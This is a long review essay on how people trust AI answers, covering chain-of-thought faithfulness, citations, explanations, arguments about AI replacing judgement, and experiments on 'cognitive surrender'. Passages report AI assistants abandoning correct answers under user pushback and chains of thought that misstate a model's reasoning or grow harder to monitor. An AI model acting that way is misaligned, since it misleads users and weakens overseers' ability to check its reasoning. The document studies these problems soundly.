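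Researchers have also found evidence without planting hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, so its reasoning must be wrong at least once. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the steps models displayed when they gave opposite answers to the same question. The text of these steps was 96 per cent as similar as the text of steps displayed with matching answers, though GPT-4o's reasoning did change when its answer changed. Some similarity is expected because the question was the same, but a reader could hardly have predicted the answer from such steps.

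Chains of thought seem more trustworthy on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that chains of thought tend to reflect a model's reasoning when the model needs them to reach the answer, but that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Newer models are not necessarily easier to inspect. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI described its latest model's reasoning as substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

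### Citations

Ordinary users can rarely check an AI system's reasoning, but they can often check its citations. A citation does not necessarily show where an answer came from, because a system can write the answer first and then look for a page that agrees with it. The answer's origin may not matter to the reader if the page is reliable and supports the claim.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, and attached no links, one link or five links to its answers. Some people got links that a search engine had found for the finished answer, and others got links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although random links raised trust less than relevant ones. People trusted answers with five links no more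 than answers with one.

Participants checked the links on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 per cent. This overstates how much they read, because hovering over a link to see its address counted as a check. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but Ding and colleagues expected this because doubtful people are more likely to check. The result therefore does not show that checking lowered their trust.

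People check even less in everyday searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 per cent of visits to these pages, and on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. The study counted clicks on only the first three cited links. It cannot show that the summaries caused the difference in clicks on ordinary results, though the gap remained after allowing for the user and the wording of the search. Many people may have had no need to check, for instance if they only wanted a shop's opening hours.

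If people seldom open the links, they will seldom notice bad ones. Journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in a study by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters (EBU, 2025). They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. According to the full report, Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, and each of the others in less than 25 per cent. If all four gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17 per cent.

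ASIS International reports that the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems of any kind had fallen from 51 per cent in the BBC's first study, in February 2025, to 37 per cent. Chapekis and colleagues cite a later audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care, which found that Google's AI Overviews appeared in 84 per cent of them, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

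Opening a link may not be enough to check an answer if the page is long and the supporting passage is not identified. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, call citations "decorative" if they do not let readers inspect how a claim relates to its evidence. They compare two clinicians whose systems use the same model. The first asks a general chatbot. The second uses a system that also retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them apart from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. The second clinician can check the summary against the guideline without knowing any more about how the model works.

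### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation that gives people good reasons should make them more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this by having people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

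Explanations may not help doctors much either when an AI is biased. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from case histories and chest X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate program raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. A deliberately biased program, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Highlighting should have helped clinicians notice the bias, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The gap between the two falls was small enough to be due to chance.

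*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reviews other clinical experiments with similar results, including some in which specific explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice. In one experiment, some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and, instead of taking this as a warning, concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Lange feared that users of artificial authorities would respond in much this way.

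Expertise seems to help users judge an AI's advice. The same review describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Laypeople who saw explanations, including some written by a language model, became more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice. This is unfortunate because patients need explanations most and are least able to judge them.

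Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation marked a route they could quickly follow by eye. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer almost as quickly without help. A quotation from a drug's leaflet, with a link to the exact passage, might help the patient in the same way. If she instead gets three fluent paragraphs about how the drug works, she may not be willing to spend the time needed to check them.

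## The argument that AI answers replace judgement as earlier tools did not

Some critics would object to chatbots even if every explanation were accurate and every link supported the claim beside it. They think earlier tools took over some of the work of thinking, whereas AI systems take over judgement. People have complained about new aids to thought for at least 2,400 years, and most of those aids now look harmless. Whether AI is different depends on what each earlier tool did for its users and what they still had to do themselves.

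### Writing, calculators and encyclopaedias

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves. He also predicts that they will read a great deal without being taught, and so will seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words again.

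Writing took over the job of storing information, but readers still had to understand a text and decide whether to believe it. They could also now compare two accounts side by side, which is hard to do with speeches. Thamus's remark about seeming wise is closer to the complaint about AI, since it concerns people who mistake having a text for understanding it.

A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user still has to decide what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. In an American national test in the early 1980s, 13-year-olds had to say how many buses an army needs to move 1,128 soldiers if each bus holds 36. About 70 per cent did the division correctly, but only 23 per cent gave the right answer, 32. Many wrote "31 remainder 12". A calculator would have done the division without correcting that mistake. Arithmetic also does not require anyone to weigh one authority against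 another.

Encyclopaedias took over more of the reader's judgement, because they gave conclusions that experts had reached by comparing sources the reader never saw. *Smartphones and Cognition*, a review of research, calls the multi-volume encyclopaedia the closest approximation to the web before the web existed, though its price and weight kept most people from having one at hand. But encyclopaedia articles were written for everybody, so a patient who read how doctors usually prevent strokes still had to work out whether any of it applied to her. Every reader also saw the same text, so a specialist who found a mistake could warn all of them.

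### Search engines and the Google effect

A search engine finds and ranks documents. Its users choose the search terms, decide which pages to open, and compare what they find. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) gives the example of someone who asks who can help her avoid eviction. The results might include government offices, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in her position. By looking through them, she learns what kinds of help exist, which she did not know enough to ask about.

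Early worries about search engines mostly concerned memory, as Thamus's had. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on what became known as the Google effect. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who thought the computer would erase the statements later recalled more of them than those who thought it would save them, whether or not the researchers had told them to remember. Another experiment had a similar result when people had to recognise statements instead of recalling them. In a third, people remembered which folder a statement was in better than the statement itself. In the remaining experiment, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" after hard trivia questions, which Sparrow and her colleagues took as a sign that they were thinking about the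 internet.

The best-known attempt to replicate this work, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2018, repeated only the colour-naming experiment. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a register of replications, records the attempt as a failure (p = 0.26 in the first round and 0.45 with all the data). Sparrow objected to several details, including that the replicators had shown each word more than once and that some of the computer terms dated from 2006, when she ran the original. A German team changed the design to address her criticisms and tested 117 people. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* reports that the data from the 89 people in the team's main analysis were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

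The Hechinger Report presents the 2018 result as evidence against the effect on memory, but neither of these replications tested memory. A later study that did, *Internet use, users, and cognition*, again found that people recalled more of the statements they thought the computer had erased, but found no significant difference between their recall of statements and of folders. It also compares the result with older findings that people remember less of what someone tells them they may forget, which suggests that the effect has little to do with the internet. In any case, someone who has forgotten the fact about ostriches can still judge the page where she looks it up.

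The philosopher Michael Lynch came closer to the present complaint in *The Internet of Us* (2016). He calls knowledge gained by searching online "Google-knowing" and treats it as a way of taking in facts, much like believing what one is told. He accepts that it can be real knowledge, but he thinks people also need to be able to give reasons that others can assess and to understand how facts fit together. He argues that downloading more facts provides neither ability. He imagines a society where people have had the internet wired into their brains for generations. If a disaster destroyed the network, they would feel as if they had gone blind, because they would have lost the habit of finding things out in other ways.

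Lynch made this complaint about search engines, which critics of AI now praise for keeping people's judgement active. *Talking and Thinking with AI* (Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik, 2025) quotes a later book in which he calls an information culture corrupt when people claim to follow some rules of evidence but mostly follow others. An example would be a person who says she checks her sources but usually believes the first result.

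### The argument in steps

Put together from its various versions, the argument against AI answers runs as follows:

1. A search engine left its users to choose, compare and weigh sources.
2. An AI system carries out these steps itself, where the user cannot see them.
3. It does this on nearly every subject.
4. Its fluent answers hide uncertainty and disagreement.
5. So the user ends up with a conclusion without having judged the matter.

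Shah and Bender made much of this case before ChatGPT existed, in response to Google's plans for search engines that would answer questions like an expert. They thought such a system would seem too authoritative, because an answer suggests there is no need to look further. It would also hide the range of sources available by blending several into one text. The person facing eviction might get a paragraph based partly on a predatory company's website and never learn that the charities existed.

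Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible text replaces the evaluation of a claim, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They hold that epistemia persists even when every answer is correct.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) describe a move "from search engines to oracles" in *AI as Part of Self*. They argue that earlier tools supported particular mental tasks, whereas AI also explains, weighs alternatives and recommends what to do. Its users may feel they understand an answer because it always comes with an explanation, while they lose the ability to check where the answer came from.

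### How well the premises hold

Search engines let people compare sources, but people often didn't. In an experiment reported in 2007, Bing Pan and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Google's results. Students still tended to click on links near the top, although these were now the least relevant. In the American browsing records described in the last section, people did not click on an ordinary result in about 85 per cent of visits to results pages without an AI summary. Some of them probably saw what they needed on the results page.

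Search engines had also begun to answer questions of judgement directly. Shah and Bender mention that in 2021 Google answered a question about the ugliest language in India by naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. A person who read only that answer did not compare any sources. AI answers therefore remove an opportunity to judge that many people were already not using.

The argument that AI answers replace judgement applies mainly to questions on which sources disagree or whose answer depends on who is asking. Shah and Bender distinguish looking up a fact, such as the height of Mount Fuji, from asking how to prepare for climbing it. Someone who asks for the height loses nothing of value by not comparing five websites.

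The critics disagree about whether an AI system chooses and weighs sources. Gutoreva and colleagues say it does. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny it, because they think a language model only continues text in a likely way and cannot test a claim or recognise that it doesn't know something. If Gutoreva and colleagues are right, a patient who believes a chatbot about her stroke drug relies on an assessment she did not make, much as she relies on her doctor's, whereas the view of Quattrociocchi and colleagues implies that there is no assessment for her to rely on.

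Their denial seems too strong. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models gave multiple-choice answers probabilities that matched fairly well how often those answers were right. The 2025 study that traced how a Claude model adds two numbers also found parts of the network that respond to whether a name is familiar and affect whether the model declines to answer. So a model can contain some information about its own reliability, even if the user can't tell this from its wording.

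The patient sees little of the process in either case. Many chatbots now search the web and list some of the pages they used, an improvement on the systems Shah and Bender had in mind. But the list does not show her which other pages the search found or why the chatbot did not use them.

AI systems combine features that earlier tools had only separately, giving finished answers on almost any subject and fitting them to the question a particular person asked. A calculator gives finished answers in only one subject. Search engines and encyclopaedias cover nearly every subject, but a search engine mostly leaves the user to work out the answer, and an encyclopaedia does not fit its articles to a reader's question. The difference matters because someone who hands over only her arithmetic still uses her judgement on other subjects. AI's range makes it possible to hand over most subjects, but finding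 out whether many people do so requires evidence about how they use it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to psychological research in which people treated fluency (ease of reading) and a confident manner as signs of truth. In a mock trial, jurors found confident witnesses more credible. In another experiment, people preferred a highly confident eyewitness to a cautious one, and began to discount confidence only after learning from experience that it was a poor guide. Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey add in *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (2025) that AI summaries tend to leave out words such as "might" and "may".

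But a list of links can also mislead people about disagreement. Shah and Bender concede that search engines may show pages from fringe groups beside credible ones. A patient who finds five pages in favour of a drug and five against it might think specialists are evenly divided when nearly all recommend it. An answer that correctly reported their agreement would give her better evidence than the ten links. A fluent answer therefore hides disagreement only when it fails to mention it, and some systems will do this more than others.

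Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They show that a person can get an answer without judging the matter, but she might still judge it after reading the answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves say that AI makes evaluation "optional". The argument also needs the premise that people who do not have to judge usually don't.

### Objections and replies

Doctors give finished answers too, and few people think this destroys their patients' judgement. Emily Bender extends her criticism to human experts, telling MIT Technology Review (2022) that it is "infantilizing" to suppose that people get information by asking an expert who just gives it to them. Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts makes her view hard to accept.

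Bender gives a better reply in the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), where she describes looking up the number of a 24-hour advice nurse for a friend. The number she got was for a service that did not fit the friend's health plan, and they waited a long time on hold to reach a nurse who could not help. Bender says that a person might have told her that the answer depended on other facts, and that a list of links would have shown her that there were different plans. Similarly, a good doctor asks about a patient's kidneys before recommending a drug.

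Chatbots can now ask such questions too, so the strength of this reply depends on how well a given system asks them. A more lasting difference is that the doctor has examined the patient's case and is accountable for her advice. An encyclopaedia's editors have not examined the case, but they are accountable for what they print. Still, the objection shows that accepting a finished answer is not in itself a loss of self-government.

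Others object that ranking was already a form of judgement. Google's program used a secret method to determine which pages people saw first, and Pattison and colleagues accept that this narrowed what people found. They reply that users could at least see the competing links, whereas a summary gives them a single verdict. This reply is partly right. A ranking affects what someone reads first, but she still draws her own conclusion and can scroll past the top result if it looks suspicious. A summary may also combine two pages into a claim that neither makes, so no link will lead her to a source for it. But the change is small for someone who always believed the top result.

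Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik add that searchers were never well placed to judge. People normally assess a speaker partly by face, tone of voice and reputation, but a web page has few of these cues, or its owner can fake them with a professional design. They still think that people who used search did part of the work of inquiry themselves.

A user can also question an AI system, which she cannot do with a book, so AI seems to avoid the fault that Socrates found in writing. The patient can ask what the trials measured, whether the advice would change if she were over 75, and what a doctor who disagreed would say. A person who asks such questions is using her judgement.

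The best reply is that questioning a source helps only if its answers depend on the evidence. Socrates wanted an author who could defend what he had written. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user said she thought they were wrong and asked if they were sure. Newer models may do this less, but a patient who gets a different answer after pressing the system cannot easily tell whether it has corrected a mistake or made one. She also has to think of what to ask, whereas on a page of search results she may notice a headline that contradicts the others without looking for it. This reply shows that questioning works best for people who already know where an answer is likely to be weak, not that it is useless.

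A more radical objection is that the tool is not separate from its user. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in the notebook, as another person would search her memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. If a chatbot can be part of the patient's mind in the same way, its judgement is hers, and she has not handed her judgement to anyone else.

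Otto's notebook differs from a chatbot in an important way, because Otto wrote the address in it himself after accepting it as true, while a chatbot's answer to a new question is one the user has never considered. Clark and Chalmers mention this past endorsement as a feature of Otto's case, though they were unsure whether a belief requires it. They also say that Otto automatically accepts what he finds in the notebook. If automatic acceptance is what makes a tool part of someone's mind, a chatbot qualifies best when its user never questions it, and the most credulous users would count as the most autonomous.

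Gutoreva and colleagues accept that AI is becoming part of the people who use it, but do not find this reassuring. If AI affects what people notice and which options they consider, it may weaken the abilities they need to supervise it. They recommend designing the person and the system together, so that each corrects the other. They admit that nobody has directly tested their framework, and it is not clear how an experiment could distinguish a tool that is part of someone from one that she uses all day.

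Finally, someone who sees autonomy as self-government can rightly say that judging which tool to trust is still judging. On a graded account like Bracker and van Woudenberg's, a person who chooses her tools carefully keeps a good deal of autonomy. But she may use that judgement much less often. A patient who searches ten times has ten sets of sources to assess, while one who settles on a chatbot may assess it once and then rely on it for years, on subjects it may handle much less well than the ones she tested. The breadth of AI supports the argument most strongly here, because people find out that a chatbot is unreliable mostly by asking it about things they know, so a person who judged nothing else for herself would soon be unable to judge her tools.

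### The practice around the model

Cabitza and Colombo criticise the theory behind epistemia but accept its warning. They argue that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare people and language models on different levels. The comparison includes the person's body and the colleagues, instruments and institutions that correct her mistakes, but leaves out the search tools, interface, users and organisations that surround a model in practice. Cabitza and Colombo point out that people on their own also confuse correlation with cause and are overconfident. Practices such as keeping records and repeating experiments do much to make human knowledge reliable. Astronomers can learn from a telescope, even though it does not see as they do, because they have ways of checking what it shows.

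On this view, whether a model can judge matters less than whether someone checks its answer before anyone acts on it. Cabitza and Colombo use the term "eikotic closure" (from a Greek word for what is likely) for presenting a plausible answer as if the inquiry were over. They see this as a design choice, since the same model could present the same answer as a provisional summary that shows its gaps and conflicts. Ozturkcan (2026) similarly argues in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures* that the harms of AI summaries depend on design and policy, such as whether sources are clearly visible, and do not follow from automation itself.

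Quattrociocchi and colleagues foresaw part of this reply. They regard search tools, external memory and training on human feedback as partial remedies that may even worsen the problem by making answers more persuasive. Cabitza and Colombo respond that Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude this only because they have already decided that judgement must happen inside the model. That response seems right for the clinician whose system shows her the guideline and makes her sign for each claim. The hospital has kept the steps that, according to the argument, AI removes, so the argument's conclusion does not apply to her.

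The reply is much weaker for a patient at home. She has no colleague to countersign the answer, so nobody checks it unless she does. Her chatbot may display its sources clearly, but people seldom open them, as the last section showed. Cabitza and Colombo give a better account of where judgement can take place, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues may still be right that it often doesn't take place in ordinary use.

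### What would confirm or refute the argument

Several of the argument's premises are empirical. Researchers could find out whether search users compared sources by examining records of which pages they opened and asking them about what they read. The argument would be much weaker if most users believed the first page they saw, even on questions where sources conflict. Researchers can also test whether an AI system weighs its sources by changing the pages it retrieves. If they replace a weak study against its answer with a strong one and the answer stays the same, the system has not weighed the studies, regardless of the explanation it gives.

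How much AI's breadth matters depends on whether the same people rely on it for their health, money, work and politics or mainly for a few tasks, which usage records could show. To test whether fluent answers hide disagreement, researchers could collect questions that divide experts and count how often AI answers mention the disagreement. They would also need to measure whether mentioning it makes readers less confident, because readers may not take it in.

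The conclusion depends most on the missing premise, that people seldom judge when they don't have to. An experiment could give two groups the same facts with the same planted error, as separate pages for one group and as a finished answer for the other. If both groups caught the error equally often and could explain the subject equally well, the argument would fail for that kind of task, even if its supporters were right about language models. If the group with the finished answer did worse, the result wouldn't show whether the difference would last once people had learned where the system tends to go wrong. Melumad and Yun have compared what people learn from links and from AI summaries, and Shaw and Nave have measured how often people adopt an AI system's wrong answers.

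## Experiments on how people take up AI answers, 2011 to 2026

Researchers had studied trust in automated advice for decades before chatbots, with results that seem to conflict. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, in which people with an automated aid miss problems it does not flag, or follow its recommendations even when reliable instruments contradict them. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported an opposite tendency, which they called algorithm aversion. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it forecast better than a person. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported algorithm appreciation. Their participants changed their estimates more when they thought advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came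 from other people.

These findings are more consistent than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants who had seen the model's errors lost faith in it and chose it much less often than those who had not. Logg's participants saw no errors. People therefore seem to trust an algorithm a good deal at first and to lose that trust when they notice a failure. In the studies of automation bias, participants could have noticed the failures by checking other instruments, but they had stopped looking. Chatbot users may often miss failures too, because a chatbot's wrong answers look much like its right ones.

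### Shaw and Nave's puzzles

The argument that AI answers replace judgement assumes that people who don't have to judge an answer usually don't. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested something close to this assumption in three experiments with 1,372 people, after registering their hypotheses. Each person tried seven puzzles that suggest an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

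Psychologists often explain such mistakes by distinguishing quick intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, which people can use in two ways. In cognitive offloading, they hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

Study 1 took place in a laboratory, where 121 people solved the puzzles alone and another 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way. Participants could ask it whatever they liked, or ignore it.

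Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They solved 71.0 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they did not consult it. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent.

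The 79.8 per cent figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway. Suppose that people who consulted it would have done as well alone as everybody else, which fits the published figures closely. Of every 100 puzzles on which they read a wrong answer, they would have got about 54 wrong alone. They accepted the wrong answer on about 80, so the chatbot added roughly 26 mistakes, and most of the mistakes would have happened without it.

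This also makes it hard to say how many people surrendered. Someone might wrongly work out that the ball costs 10 cents, open the chat to check, and find the same answer there. Shaw and Nave would count her as having surrendered even though she had reasoned about the problem, because they treat every accepted wrong answer as surrender and every successful correction as offloading. Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they classify 73.2 per cent of cases as surrender and 19.7 per cent as offloading. In the other 7.1 per cent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. These categories are based on final answers, so they cannot show how much people thought beforehand.

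The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those with access to it rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 per cent on average, compared with 65.3 per cent for those without. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. The group without AI was already overconfident by about 20 percentage points. People with the chatbot solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles overall, so the chatbot increased overconfidence to about 26 points.

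### Time limits, rewards and feedback

Study 2 tested the effect of time pressure. Of its 485 participants, 228 had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot for six of the seven puzzles and did one alone as a baseline. On that puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent.

When the chatbot was correct, people who used it at least twice got 80.0 per cent right without a time limit and 71.3 per cent with one. When it was wrong, they got 20.4 and 12.1 per cent. Even with a time limit, those with a correct chatbot did far better than people with no time limit and no AI. People who used the chatbot once or never scored about as well as those without AI. Participants chose how often to use it, so the comparison partly reflects what kinds of people they were.

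In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave 238 of 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for participants who received neither rewards nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious in general.

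Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce surrender, but the accuracy figures support this less clearly. On the puzzle without AI, people given rewards and feedback scored 64.2 per cent and the others 42.4 per cent. When the chatbot was wrong, these scores fell to 45.5 and 30.7 per cent, drops of about 19 and 12 points. The people given rewards and feedback made fewer mistakes mainly because they thought harder about everything, not because wrong advice harmed them less. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, since each baseline rests on one puzzle per person. The experiment also cannot show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people got both.

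In Study 1, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following its wrong answers. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds. Those who said they enjoy thinking hard consulted the chatbot less, but when they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, however, so some people may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

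### How accurate an assistant must be to help

Planting errors in half of the answers shows how people respond to mistakes, but chatbots are seldom wrong so often about simple puzzles. The results can be used to work out how good an assistant must be before people are better off with it. Suppose it is right with probability *p*, and people behave as they did in Study 1. Their expected score, in per cent, is

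71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

Access makes no difference on average when this equals the 45.8 per cent that people scored alone:

*p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36

So access helps if the assistant is right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Sampling error makes this figure uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Study 3 gives two more estimates.

| | Alone (%) | AI right (%) | AI wrong (%) | Break-even (%) |
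|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 36 |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 31 |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 53 |

An assistant could help people while being less accurate than they were, because they rejected its wrong answers more often than its correct ones. If they had copied every answer, it would have had to be right about 46 per cent of the time, as often as they were on their own, to avoid making them less accurate. Even in Study 1, then, people were judging the answers to some extent. The careful people in Study 3 needed a more accurate assistant mainly because they did better on their own.

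An assistant that was right 95 per cent of the time would raise the average score in Study 1 to about 69 per cent, while someone who copied all its answers would score 95 per cent. People would lose far more by not consulting it than by following its errors.

The calculation assumes that behaviour stays the same, which it might not. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitoring an automated system missed more of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Someone whose assistant has been right forty times in a row may not read the forty-first answer. The threshold is also an average over questions, so a person who would have answered a particular question correctly still loses by following a wrong answer, and she cannot tell in advance which questions these are.

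### Whether surrender is irrational

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, since it can be best to defer to a system that is usually right. Their participants had good reason to think the chatbot was such a system, because chatbots of that generation usually solved puzzles like these and nobody had told the participants about the planted errors. If a person expects the chatbot to be right 90 per cent of the time and herself 46 per cent, she can expect to be right more often by accepting its answer.

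However, anyone who doubted the answer of 10 cents could have checked it in a few seconds by adding two prices. A patient who accepts a chatbot's advice about a drug usually has no such check. Accepting a claim blindly seems worse when it is so easy to check, though checking must also be worth the trouble. In Studies 1 and 2, participants earned nothing extra for a correct answer. When people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned how they had done, they rejected wrong answers about twice as often. Some of what looks like surrender may be a sensible reluctance to work hard on an unimportant puzzle.

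But even with rewards and feedback, people followed nearly 58 per cent of the wrong answers. Each time they learned that an answer copied from the chatbot was wrong, they gained a reason not to trust it, and after two or three such errors, continuing to copy is hard to defend. The 58 per cent is an average over all the puzzles, including early ones that came before they had much feedback, so it does not measure how many people kept copying after learning that several copied answers were wrong.

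Shaw and Nave also warn that people may not know when or why they have deferred to the chatbot, and may come to think of its reasoning as their own. This is a problem however often the chatbot is right, and if autonomy is self-government, it matters more than the number of errors. Someone who believes she solved the puzzle herself cannot ask whether the chatbot she relied on deserves her trust. The higher confidence in Study 1 fits this worry but does not establish it, because trust in the chatbot could also have made people more confident.

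*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy. Keren's cautious user, who believed an answer only when she and an authority agreed, would have to resist this tendency to suspend judgement when they disagreed.

In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that the theory behind the experiments, which treats the chatbot as a third system of thought, captures something important but faces significant challenges. They prefer their own account, in which AI is a "System 0" that comes before intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave's participants read each puzzle before deciding whether to open the chat, so the experiments could not detect an influence on which questions people ask or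 which facts they notice. The finding that people's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's does not depend on either theory.

The choice of puzzles is a more serious limitation. Psychologists designed them to make a particular wrong answer tempting, and the chatbot's errors were exactly those answers, so it confirmed what many people already thought. Real chatbots also make mistakes that match no intuition the user had, such as inventing a court case. Users might be more suspicious of these mistakes, or might have nothing to compare them with. Real mistakes also tend to come on harder or more obscure questions, where users are less able to catch them. Shaw and Nave add that they observed each person for only one short session, so they cannot say whether people learn over months which answers to doubt.

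### Summaries compared with web links

Shaw and Nave compared people who had a chatbot with people who had no aid. Critics of AI answers usually compare chatbots with search engines. Melumad and Yun (2025) tested that comparison in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, which reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. They expected people who get a ready-made summary to learn less deeply, because they don't have to find sources and put them together.

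*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main designs. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some learned about it from ChatGPT and others from Google, and then they all wrote advice for the friend. Those who used ChatGPT might have done worse just because it gave them poorer information, so in the second experiment 1,979 people typed one query and all received the same facts. Melumad and Yun presented these either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment used Google for both conditions, comparing its ordinary search results with its AI Overviews on how to live more healthily.

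The results were mostly consistent. People who read summaries spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things, put less thought and time into their advice, and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was also shorter, less original, and more alike from person to person. When the summaries included live web links, people who read them still reported learning less deeply, which is unsurprising if users seldom open such links.

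Melumad and Yun then asked other people to rate the advice without telling them how the writers had researched it. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 raters found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. This result is valuable because it does not rely on the writers' accounts of themselves.

The experiment that held the facts constant is the most important one for the argument about judgement. It suggests that the form of an answer affects how much work people do with it, even if the content is as good as what the links provide. But the experiment contained no planted error, so it did not test whether readers of links would catch a mistake that readers of the summary missed. Advice to a friend is also only an indirect measure of understanding, since a person who understands gardening well might write three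 lines because she wants to finish. Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, though later experiments found similar results with topics that mattered more to the participants.

The similarity of the advice is a separate concern. Five friends who have all read much the same summary do not give five independent opinions, even if the summary is excellent.

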